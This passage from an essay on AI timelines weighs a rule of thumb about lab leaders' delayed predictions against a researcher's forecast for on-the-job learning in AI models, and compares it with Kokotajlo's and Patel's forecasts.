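Todd's rule of thumb was to expect lab leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months. Douglas was predicting about a year ahead, so multiplying that year by one to three gives a range from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028.

The same rule also allows a shorter range. A six-month prediction that comes true after 18 months took three times as long as expected and was 12 months late. If delays don't grow with the length of the forecast, Douglas's range ends in late 2027. We can't tell from Todd's examples whether to multiply a one-year prediction or add a fixed delay to it.

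There are better reasons to doubt that the rule applies to Douglas's prediction. The rule describes the heads of AI companies, who have products to sell and investors to impress, whereas Douglas is a researcher. He may know more about the method and have less reason to exaggerate, although he was still talking publicly about his employer's field. The rule also works best for abilities that labs are already improving month by month, such as coding. If learning on the job needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the time it takes to arrive may be unrelated to the date he gave.

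Applying a multiplier to a forecast also doesn't make its target less vague. The end of 2028 would be rather late for a leading lab to start updating a shared model every day, given what Cursor has done. For human-level learning on the job, the same date would match Kokotajlo's original forecast and be at least three years earlier than Patel's.
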